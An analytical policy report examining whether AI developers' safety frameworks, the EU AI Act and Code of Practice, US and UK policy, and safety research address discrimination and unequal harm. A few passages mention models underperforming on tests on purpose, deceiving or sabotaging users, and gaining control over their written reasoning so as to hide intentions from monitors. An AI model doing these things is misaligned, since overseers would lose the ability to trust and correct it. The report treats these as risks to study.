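NVIDIA's clause comes closest to a trigger for distributional harm. Silva reports that "unlawful discrimination at scale" leads to a mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. But "unlawful" leaves out any unequal treatment that the law allows, which in Britain includes treating people worse because they are poor. "At scale" could exclude a small group, however badly a system treats its members, unless NVIDIA measures scale as a share of the group. The clause also requires only a review, so the committee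 could examine a disparity and still let the release go ahead.

Cohere's clause is broader because it applies to "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use". Most frameworks concentrate on attackers and on models that escape their operators' control, but a hiring tool can discriminate while doing exactly what an honest employer asked. Silva mentions no threshold or required response in Cohere's framework, so on this evidence discrimination is a stated concern that does not trigger any specific action.

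Developers borrow from one another, which may help explain why so many of their frameworks cover the same dangers. OpenAI acknowledges that a Meta framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to cover, and that its reports on abilities and safeguards follow Anthropic's example. According to GovAI, such frameworks have also formed a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anything the early frameworks left out could therefore be missing from later ones and from the laws that drew on them. Silva adds that companies designed these documents internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with the communities affected.

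### Why unequal harm does not qualify

OpenAI is unusually open about how it decides which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Discrimination is clearly plausible. It is arguably measurable, because researchers already have bias benchmarks and experiments that change only a person's apparent identity, though the results depend on the setting.

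Algorithmic discrimination fits the remaining criteria less well. "Net new" means that nobody could have brought about the same outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Amazon's résumé program and COMPAS both predate 2021, so ordinary algorithmic discrimination fails this test. One model that made decisions for thousands of employers might pass it, since the scale would be new. The last criterion excludes most harms that build up slowly and can still be remedied. For example, a lender can reconsider a refused loan, although the applicant may have lost the house by then.

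Severity is the hardest criterion for these harms to meet. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a biased lending model cost each person it wrongly refused $1,000, it would have to refuse 200 million people to cause $200 billion in damage. Fixed thresholds also work against small groups, because even the death of everyone in a community of 900 would fall short of "thousands".

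OpenAI's governance framework sets a much lower bar. It includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The "single incident" condition could still exclude much distributional harm. A chemical attack that killed 60 people in an afternoon would plainly count. But if a medical model misses a disease more often in one ethnic group, and 60 people die as a result over a year in dozens of hospitals, it is unclear whether this is one incident or 60.

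A risk can be listed as a category without having a set level that triggers action. Harmful manipulation is one of the four categories in the governance framework, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no working levels for it. The company thinks that monitoring after release would deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. If OpenAI ever added discrimination as a category, it could take the same approach.

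### The companies' reasons

Both companies defend their frameworks' narrow scope as a way to stay focused. Anthropic wants its policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This is a reasonable argument for keeping discrimination out of a document about catastrophes, since a committee responsible for both pandemics and résumé screening might handle both badly. But a company could write a second document with lower thresholds for other harms, and OpenAI's governance framework shows that it is willing to maintain more than one document.

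Both companies also point to work they do elsewhere. Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on how AI affects society. OpenAI mentions safeguards for less severe risks and its continuing study of how to prevent bias in its products.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. It gives a developer grounds to cut off a landlord who uses the model to reject tenants of one ethnicity. It helps much less when the landlord asks for a fair ranking of applicants and the model produces a biased one, because the fault then lies in the developer's product. Researchers can find that fault, but a research programme does not oblige those in charge of a release to wait for its findings or act on them. Usage policies and research may well reduce unequal harm, but they do so at the company's discretion, which a trigger in a safety framework is meant to limit.

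Discrimination law may also address unequal harms, since it binds employers, lenders and landlords who use AI and can compensate people they have wronged. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that its policy does not cover. But the law usually applies after the harm has happened, and a rejected applicant who sees only one decision may never learn that a whole group fared worse. The developer is often the only party able to test the model across all its uses before release. Where the law does not protect people on low incomes, it gives the developer no reason to test for harm to them.

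A more technical reason is that the existing tests for dangerous abilities are little use for measuring group harm. In these tests, OpenAI tries to find the most a determined attacker could get out of a model, so it uses a version that hardly ever refuses. Testing for bias means finding out what the ordinary version does for ordinary people. Yet the companies already look at how models tend to behave as well as what they can do. Anthropic recommends providing evidence that models do not tend to deceive or sabotage users, and OpenAI studies whether models deliberately underperform in tests. A trigger for unequal harm would need new tests, but it would fit into frameworks of this kind.

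### What a system card measures

A system card can cover harms that the framework leaves out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven points that the company considers most important in the system card for GPT-6 Astra: cyberattacks, resistance to manipulation by users, the model's alignment, two aspects of monitoring, behaviour in browsers and workplaces, and high-risk conversations. The last point mentions one group of users, those under 18. None of the seven mentions bias or differences between languages. The list shows what OpenAI chose to emphasise, not everything it tested.

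OpenAI sets stricter limits for users it knows or believes to be under 18, because some risks may have "outsized or more severe impacts" on them. For instance, the model should not engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI tests the model on six subjects: eating disorders, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and self-harm. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six.

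This is a safeguard for a group at higher risk, and it shows that a developer can write a separate standard for one group of users without waiting for thousands of deaths. But OpenAI ran the tests with the protections for minors switched on, so the scores leave out teenagers whom the company mistakes for adults. It used deliberately difficult conversations, so the results do not show how often teenagers get harmful answers in normal use. It also reports a single score for each subject, which would hide an intersectional harm if, for example, the model handled conversations about eating disorders worse with girls than with boys.

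The card's tests of health advice show how an average can hide worse results for some patients. OpenAI used HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer health questions. Astra scored 58.3 on the main version, up from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, after adjusting for answer length. On a version for clinicians, the score rose from 60.5 to 64.7. The table gives only one score per model for each version. If 95% of the questions on the main version came from one group of patients and that group's score rose by 2 points, the score for everyone else could have fallen by 12 points and the overall gain would still be 1.3. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out from the table. OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks shows that it can take a danger seriously even when it isn't sure the danger exists.

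Another test measured how the model responded to forbidden requests that combined text and images. Astra generally improved on its predecessor but did worse on hate. OpenAI notes that this decline was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, though a small test can also miss a real decline. The test measures whether a model helps people produce hateful material, so a model could refuse every such request and still give worse medical advice to the groups it attacks.

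OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from difficult conversations users have had with its models. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Unless OpenAI corrects for this, its tests will contain few conversations from places where few people use its products. Problems common there could then have little effect on the score, and people who stay away because the model serves them badly would not appear in the data at all.

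It is less clear whether a poor result on any of these tests could delay a release. OpenAI says it runs its main tests of harmful requests without extra safeguards so that the model's underlying behaviour meets its "safety bar", which implies some minimum standard. But it reports the results mainly as comparisons with earlier models, and a model could improve on the last one and still not be safe enough. The cyber trigger was more demanding, because OpenAI had published both the level and its consequence more than a year before Astra reached that level.

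Some subjects other than unequal harm also lack a firm limit. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write down as they work, which is harder with Astra. On tasks that asked models to control the form or content of their written reasoning, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol at similar lengths. A model with such control may be able to hide its intentions. OpenAI regards the ability to read a model's reasoning as an important safeguard, but it released Astra partly because other tests suggested that the model was better aligned. It says it will not accept further decline in this ability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it does not specify the limit.

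## What laws, public institutes and international reports cover

Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but they must obey the law. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models, but only the EU's AI Act covers harm to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Legislators and the experts who turned the Act into practical guidance disagree about whether it requires developers to look for discrimination.

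### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Since August 2025, *Article 55* has required these companies to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

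*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act lists dangers that "international approaches" had already identified. They include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". According to the recital, systemic risks grow with a model's abilities and reach, and its fairness also influences them. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation but impose no duties of their own.

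### How discrimination moved down the Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a voluntary Code of Practice that shows companies how to meet them. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

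The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice named six systemic risks. Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the sixth as "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities or societies". The second draft kept large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*.

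CDT Europe (2024), a civil society organisation in Brussels, criticised even this wording. It warned that "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect small minorities, the people whom discrimination law most needs to protect. It also objected to "illegal", because EU equality law does not list socio-economic status as a protected characteristic, although the AI Act itself bans some systems that exploit people's social or economic situation. CDT Europe proposed covering bias in any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, which would include a refused loan, whatever the size of the applicant's group.

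CDT Europe also argued that the draft prioritized speculative dangers, such as advanced cyberattacks, over discrimination that researchers had already documented. Cyberattacks are harder to call speculative now that OpenAI has decided, in 2026, to treat Astra as a Critical cyber risk, and that decision shows they belonged on the list. But the evidence of discrimination has not weakened, and a code can cover both.

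The third draft moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. This also removed the strongest form of control, because risk tiers were mandatory only for the remaining "selected" risks. The drafters confirmed this in a note quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. A tier works like the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's framework. For each selected risk, a company had to define one tier that it considered unacceptable, but it no longer had to do so for discrimination.

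### The legislators' objection and the drafters' reply

Several politicians who had negotiated the Act for the European Parliament and the EU's member states protested that they had never intended this. In their view, a model's abilities or reach determine whether its provider falls under the rules, and any provider that does must assess every kind of systemic risk the model poses, including risks to fundamental rights. They accused the drafters of confusing the criteria for which models are covered with the criteria for which risks must be assessed. They also argued that a code of practice cannot narrow a law that elected legislators have agreed on.

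*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from civil society groups to the Commission, similarly criticised the decision to make protections for fundamental rights voluntary, along with protections against child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

The drafters replied that other laws dealt better with the optional risks. They pointed to the AI Act's own rules for particular uses of AI, and to EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) goes through these laws and finds gaps in each:

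- The AI Act's rules for particular uses apply mainly to the company that builds a finished system, such as a hiring tool. That company must reduce risks that it can reasonably control through design. If the bias comes from a model it bought, it may be unable to remove it.
- Data protection law covers personal data, but its application to AI models was still unsettled, and regulators judge models case by case.
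- The Digital Services Act requires large online platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers do not run one.
- The Digital Markets Act restrains the market power of the largest technology companies. It contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The first gap matters most for unequal harm. Suppose a small firm builds a tenant-screening tool on another company's model and finds that it ranks applicants from one ethnic group too low. The firm can adjust its instructions or add a filter, but it can't retrain the model. CDT adds that the draft did not require the model's developer to tell such firms how it had checked its training data for bias. The duty would then fall on the small firm, which has less information than the developer and less power to fix the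 fault.

The drafters had a legal argument as well as a practical one. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter say the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. On this reading, a bias that cheap, older models share is a real problem but not a systemic risk under the Act. They wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies.

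CDT disputes this even on the drafters' own terms, citing research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. A bias that grows with ability could qualify under the narrow reading too. One result about one dialect can't show that bias generally grows with ability, but it is enough reason for developers not to rule out the possibility without testing.

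The Act's words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" support the drafters, because they describe the risk itself and not just the model. The recital supports the legislators, because it names bias among the dangers and treats reach as a cause of systemic risk. Excluding nearly all ordinary bias would leave that part of the recital with little purpose. The EU's courts ultimately decide what the definition means.

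### What the final Code requires

The final text improved slightly on the third draft. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They also require each company to look for others. Before it puts a model on the EU market, the company must:

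1. List the risks that the model could pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk. "Discriminatory bias" is one of the possible sources that the Code names.
3. Decide which of these risks are systemic, and add the four specified ones.
4. Analyse every systemic risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

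A company that classified discrimination as systemic would therefore have a trigger for it. But the Code makes it easy to avoid that classification, because one "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. As with OpenAI's "net new" criterion, a developer can set ordinary discrimination aside on the grounds that older systems discriminated too.

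A more cautious developer could reach the opposite conclusion, because the Code counts wide reach and damage that is hard to reverse as contributing characteristics. The Code therefore gives companies good grounds to include discrimination but leaves the decision to them.

Another contributing characteristic, "asymmetric impact", refers to a small number of people or events causing a disproportionately large effect, as when a few attackers disable a power grid. It does not refer to harm that falls unequally across groups. Protected characteristics appear under only one of the four specified risks, harmful manipulation, which can include exploiting people because of those characteristics. That risk might cover a model that targeted older people with persuasive scams, but it would not cover one that merely gave them worse medical advice.

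The Code sets high standards for tests. For example, it suggests that companies show their results are valid by using large enough samples and measuring statistical power. These measures would help with small groups, but the definition of validity does not mention separate results for each group, so a company could report only an overall average.

Samwald and colleagues state that adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign it must show the Commission that they meet the same duties in another way. According to ComplexDiscovery (2026), the Commission's AI Office gained its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, a date the EU kept when it postponed other parts of the Act. The office could therefore ask a developer why it left discrimination off its list of systemic risks. Outsiders may find it harder to question such an omission.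 CDT complained that the third draft of the Code made publishing companies' frameworks and reports the exception, whereas the second had encouraged it.

The Act also requires developers to report "serious incidents" after a model's release. CDT notes that these include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a developer learns that its model has led to unlawful discrimination, it may therefore have to tell the AI Office, even if it never listed discrimination as a risk. This check depends on someone noticing the pattern of discrimination.

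### High-risk uses and their new start date

The Act deals with discrimination much more directly where it regulates particular uses. It classes many systems as high-risk, including those that select job applicants, assess students, score people's credit or help decide who receives public benefits.

*Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to examine its data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must sufficiently represent the people on whom the system will be used and, as far as the system's purpose requires, account for where they live. A hospital tool developed on data from patients in Munich might need different data before a hospital in rural Romania could use it.

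These duties are binding and cover geography as well as ethnicity, age and sex. But they concern data and procedures, and don't limit how much results may differ between groups. Pfohl and colleagues showed with medical examples that representative data don't guarantee equal harm rates. Two companies could both follow the article and release systems with very different gaps between groups.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms each could suffer, the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if the harms occur. They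 must send the results to the authority that supervises the market.

A bank that scores loan applicants would have to carry out this assessment. A private supermarket chain that uses AI to choose its shelf stackers generally would not, although Narayanan's hiring example suggests that people in low-paid jobs are most likely to face such tools. The article does not require an organisation to abandon a system even if the assessment predicts unequal harm.

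None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring and credit tools, to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisors were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

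The delay could last much longer for existing systems. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts high-risk systems already in use before the start date unless their developers change the design significantly. An employer could keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without the new checks. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

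The amendments made bias easier to measure. Data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, which gives developers a reason not to check results by ethnic group. The Act had already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to developers of other systems and models, including general-purpose ones. A chatbot developer can now lawfully test for ethnic differences where this is strictly necessary, but the article "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

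The EU took a much firmer approach to one harm that falls mainly on women and children. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale or provision of AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The European Parliament and Council describe the images made without consent as sexual violence "in particular" against women. The ban does not require a minimum number of victims or amount of financial loss. This harm is unusually easy to define, though, because an investigator can recognise a single illegal image, while discrimination in hiring may only become visible across thousands of decisions.

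### Catastrophe laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, a state law on frontier models, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

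Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The law does not require them to measure or report discrimination.

The list of conduct alone excludes a biased hiring tool. But the single-incident condition would exclude it even if the list were longer. Suppose employers use one model to screen 40 million job applications a year, and 4 million come from members of an ethnic minority. Bias in the model costs 1% of those applicants a job, and each loses $30,000 in pay before finding another. The total is

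4,000,000 × 1% × $30,000 = $1.2 billion

This is more than the $1 billion threshold, but each rejection is a separate event that costs $30,000. Even if a court treated all the rejections by one employer as a single incident, the loss would be only $240,000 per employer if it were split equally among 5,000 employers. In general, when many people each lose the same amount, the total grows with every decision, but a single-incident rule counts only one person's loss. Lost wages also might not count as damage to property.

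The condition makes sense because almost any product that hundreds of millions of people use will contribute to large total losses. A law that added up all those losses would treat every popular model as a catastrophe, which would make the category useless for deciding which models need emergency measures. A limit on the harm rate for each group would avoid this problem, since the rate does not rise just because more people use the model. Such a limit would belong in a different law, or at least in a different part of the same one.

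The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", defined as the "death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk. This halved the number of casualties required but added the condition that the harm come from a single incident. It also limited the financial losses that count to damage to or loss of property, whereas "rights in money" might have covered lost income.

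New York's amended act takes effect in January 2027. Its main duties resemble California's, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Both states have civil rights laws that cover discrimination, and New York City also has a law on audits of hiring software, but the two states' frontier safety laws add nothing to that protection.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

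The US federal government has moved away from disparate impact, the legal doctrine that best fits algorithmic discrimination. Under this doctrine, a practice can be illegal if it excludes one group much more than others without sufficient justification, even when nobody intended to discriminate. It fits AI cases because developers and employers seldom write a rule against women or Black applicants, so the evidence of discrimination is usually a difference in results.

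On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety, which had also addressed discrimination. In April he ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

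The administration argues that this kind of liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid unequal results, and so undermines equal treatment of individuals. An employer that changes a hiring tool until every group has the same success rate may indeed have to treat some applicants differently because of their race. But measuring a gap does not require an employer to close it that way. The employer might instead find that its tool penalises an irrelevant trait, such as time out of work for childcare, and remove that rule for everyone.

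The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use. An order issued the same day required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". In federal policy, "bias" now refers largely to political slant in a model's answers.

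These orders direct federal agencies and cannot repeal statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue an employer over a hiring tool that has unequal effects. They now get much less federal help, and they need enough data about other applicants to show a pattern.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado came closest to requiring developers to act on unequal harm. A law it passed in 2024 required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Organisations that used such systems had to assess the systems' impact regularly, and a company that discovered discrimination had to inform the state's attorney general.

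The law never took effect in that form. Businesses said its duties were vague and costly, and Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to revise it. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026. In an order issued in December 2025, the president singled out the law for criticism, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. The order also created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

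In May 2026 Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new version focuses on telling people when an automated system contributes to an important decision, explaining unfavourable decisions, and letting people correct errors and ask for human review. It drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. These rights can help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they are less useful when the file is accurate and the system consistently ranks the person's group too low, because an explanation of one decision doesn't show how the system treated other people.

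### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Its early work included some tests for bias, and in 2024 it reported that image generators produced racial stereotypes. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

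The new remit still includes some harms that fall unequally. The government set up a team on criminal misuse of AI, including child sexual abuse images and fraud. The government did not ask the institute to find out whether a model gives worse advice to some groups of ordinary users.

The institute never had the power to force a company to correct a bias. The chairs of the EU Code remark in their statement that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". It can still influence developers, because several give it access to models before release and it employs leading technical experts. The change of scope means those experts no longer work on bias, but it did not remove any legal protection, and British equality law still applies to employers, lenders and police forces that use AI. AI systems are tested for bias one at a time, as with police face search.

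### International reports

The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope in a similar way, and explains why. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series to give policymakers a shared summary of the science. The first edition, published in January 2025, had a section on bias, which found that general-purpose AI can disadvantage people by race, gender, age, culture and disability, among other traits.

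The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, has no section on bias. Bengio and colleagues say that after extensive consultation they limited it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis is especially useful. A footnote acknowledges that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The new edition still discusses jobs and the uneven spread of AI between countries.

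Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and no government has to act on their findings. But their choice of subjects can matter for the law, because the AI Act requires the Code of Practice to take account of international approaches. In March 2025, CDT used this requirement to argue that the Code was inconsistent with approaches elsewhere, and cited the first edition of Bengio and colleagues' report as evidence of a wider consensus. That argument has been harder to make since the second edition.

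The two projects also share people. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and one of the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter. Marietje Schaake chaired another of those groups and was a senior adviser to the report, and Daniel Privitera worked on both projects. Because of this overlap, the two documents are not independent evidence that experts everywhere have come to see bias as a separate subject, though neither project necessarily copied the other.

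Bengio and colleagues present their narrower scope as a division of labour with the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which they expect to consider broader concerns such as human rights and fairness. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The panel addressed these broader concerns in a preliminary report published in July 2026.

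The panel's assessments are meant to inform policy and do not bind governments or companies, but they could still influence European rules. The chairs of the Code recommended that the Commission review it regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. If the panel treats discrimination as a major risk of general-purpose AI, critics of the Code can cite its assessments when they ask the Commission to restore discrimination to the list of specified risks.

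## What published safety research studies, and the dispute over its scope

Companies and regulators take many of their tests from published research. If safety researchers rarely study discrimination, a company that wanted to add a discrimination limit to its safety framework would have to look for tests in another field.

Silva and Serena Oduro, whose study also covers company frameworks, measured how often they do. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language technology and three cover ethics. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes:

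- Safety: aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.
- Ethics: harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
- Reliability: making narrower systems more robust or easier to explain.
- Other machine learning.

A second pass with longer instructions dropped papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

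In 2020 the conferences accepted 34 safety papers, 0.5% of the total. In 2025 they accepted 1,282, or 6.4%, and safety overtook ethics. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but their share of the total stayed between about 5% and 7% because the conferences were growing.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
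| Use automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyse a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Mention race | 8 papers | 442 papers |
| Name Black communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

The gap in the first row results partly from the definitions. The ethics class is defined by harm to people, and the instructions did not count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people. A paper on preventing a biological attack could therefore be among the 89% of safety papers that mention no such harm. The trend is more informative because the definitions stayed the same. The share of safety papers that mention harm to people hardly changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25, while the field grew more than thirtyfold.

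Few of the safety papers deal directly with catastrophe either. Of all the safety papers, 72% are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers deal mainly with biological risk, tests for dangerous abilities, scheming by models, or ways to control models that may be working against their users. Companies report much of their work on these subjects in system cards, which the study did not cover.

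Many ethics papers study distributional harm, including 883 on allocative harm, 690 on representational harm and 205 on quality-of-service harm. Together they make up 2.6% of all the papers, slightly less than the share on safety. Only about 6% of ethics papers focus on race, and 137 of those refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities", a phrase that can hide differences between those minorities as an overall average does. Another 42 ethics papers deal mainly with poorer countries or the legacy of colonialism. The study has no comparable counts for gender, age or income.

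### How much depends on the labels

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by having a language model from another developer relabel samples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for whether a paper belonged in the safety or ethics classes, 0.70 for whether it mentioned harm to people, and 0.91 for whether it named Black communities. It was only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper, the judgement that decided which papers stayed in the final counts. Kappa can be low when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here, and a measure designed for such cases gave 0.79.

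One author then settled the 131 judgements on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's model on 96 of them (73%). In all four of the study's errors about naming Black communities, it had missed a paper that named them, so the count of 77 is a minimum. Nobody checked for papers that both models got wrong.

The definitions matter more than these errors. Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in company frameworks. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem for the most capable models. This excludes most bias research from the safety class, so the study naturally finds little about race there. They acknowledge this and offer three measures that they say do not depend on the class labels.

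One measure is how often safety papers mention race at all, even in passing. This measure is less independent of the sorting rule than suggested, because the rule decides which papers count as safety research. But the rule does not stop a safety paper from reporting its results by race. The safety class includes 91 papers that evaluate models for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour, a category that explicitly covers biased outputs, and none of them makes race a substantial topic.

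Of the 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe racial harm in safety terms. The rest include papers showing that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, can harm speakers of African American English. However, the model that labeled each paper's vocabulary was also given the paper's class, which may have influenced the labels. "Bias" and "fairness" also count as ethics words, and a paper on racial bias can hardly avoid them.

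The best of the three is where the papers appeared, since the conferences decided that without the model. About 1 in 12 papers at the ethics conferences focus on race, compared with 1 in 170 at the language conferences and 1 in 1,800 at the machine learning conferences. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the ethics conferences. People who follow safety research at the big machine learning conferences will therefore seldom come across work on racial harm.

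These figures are based on abstracts, and a paper can report results by race without mentioning them in its abstract. The study also left out journals, workshops, preprints and conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new bias test might well appear.

### Whether the two fields work apart

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of them. They found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category, significantly more than expected by chance.

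Their other results suggest a weaker divide. They report that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration is a feature of the whole network. Co-authorship connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. But it connects only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers within the same distance, so ethics researchers are less closely linked to one another than to safety researchers. By seven steps, the separation between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

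Half of the 4,564 authors also counted as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both lists. The two studies also define safety differently. Among the 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets, Silva and Oduro classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics but only 27% of the safety papers as safety, mainly because Roytburg and Miller count general work on robustness as safety. The evidence supports the claim that researchers prefer to work within their own field, but not that the two communities are closed to each other.

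Roytburg and Miller want the fields to share tests. For example, a benchmark could require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. A developer could not then pass the benchmark by making the model refuse more questions from one group than from another.

### The case for including group harm

Silva and Oduro argue that a field claiming to protect humanity has to protect Black people from the harms they already suffer. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, white and well-off, as if he stood for everyone. In their view, the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

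Their counts are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because an ordinary division of labour would produce the same pattern. Cardiology journals, for example, publish little about cancer, but this doesn't mean cardiologists consider it unimportant.

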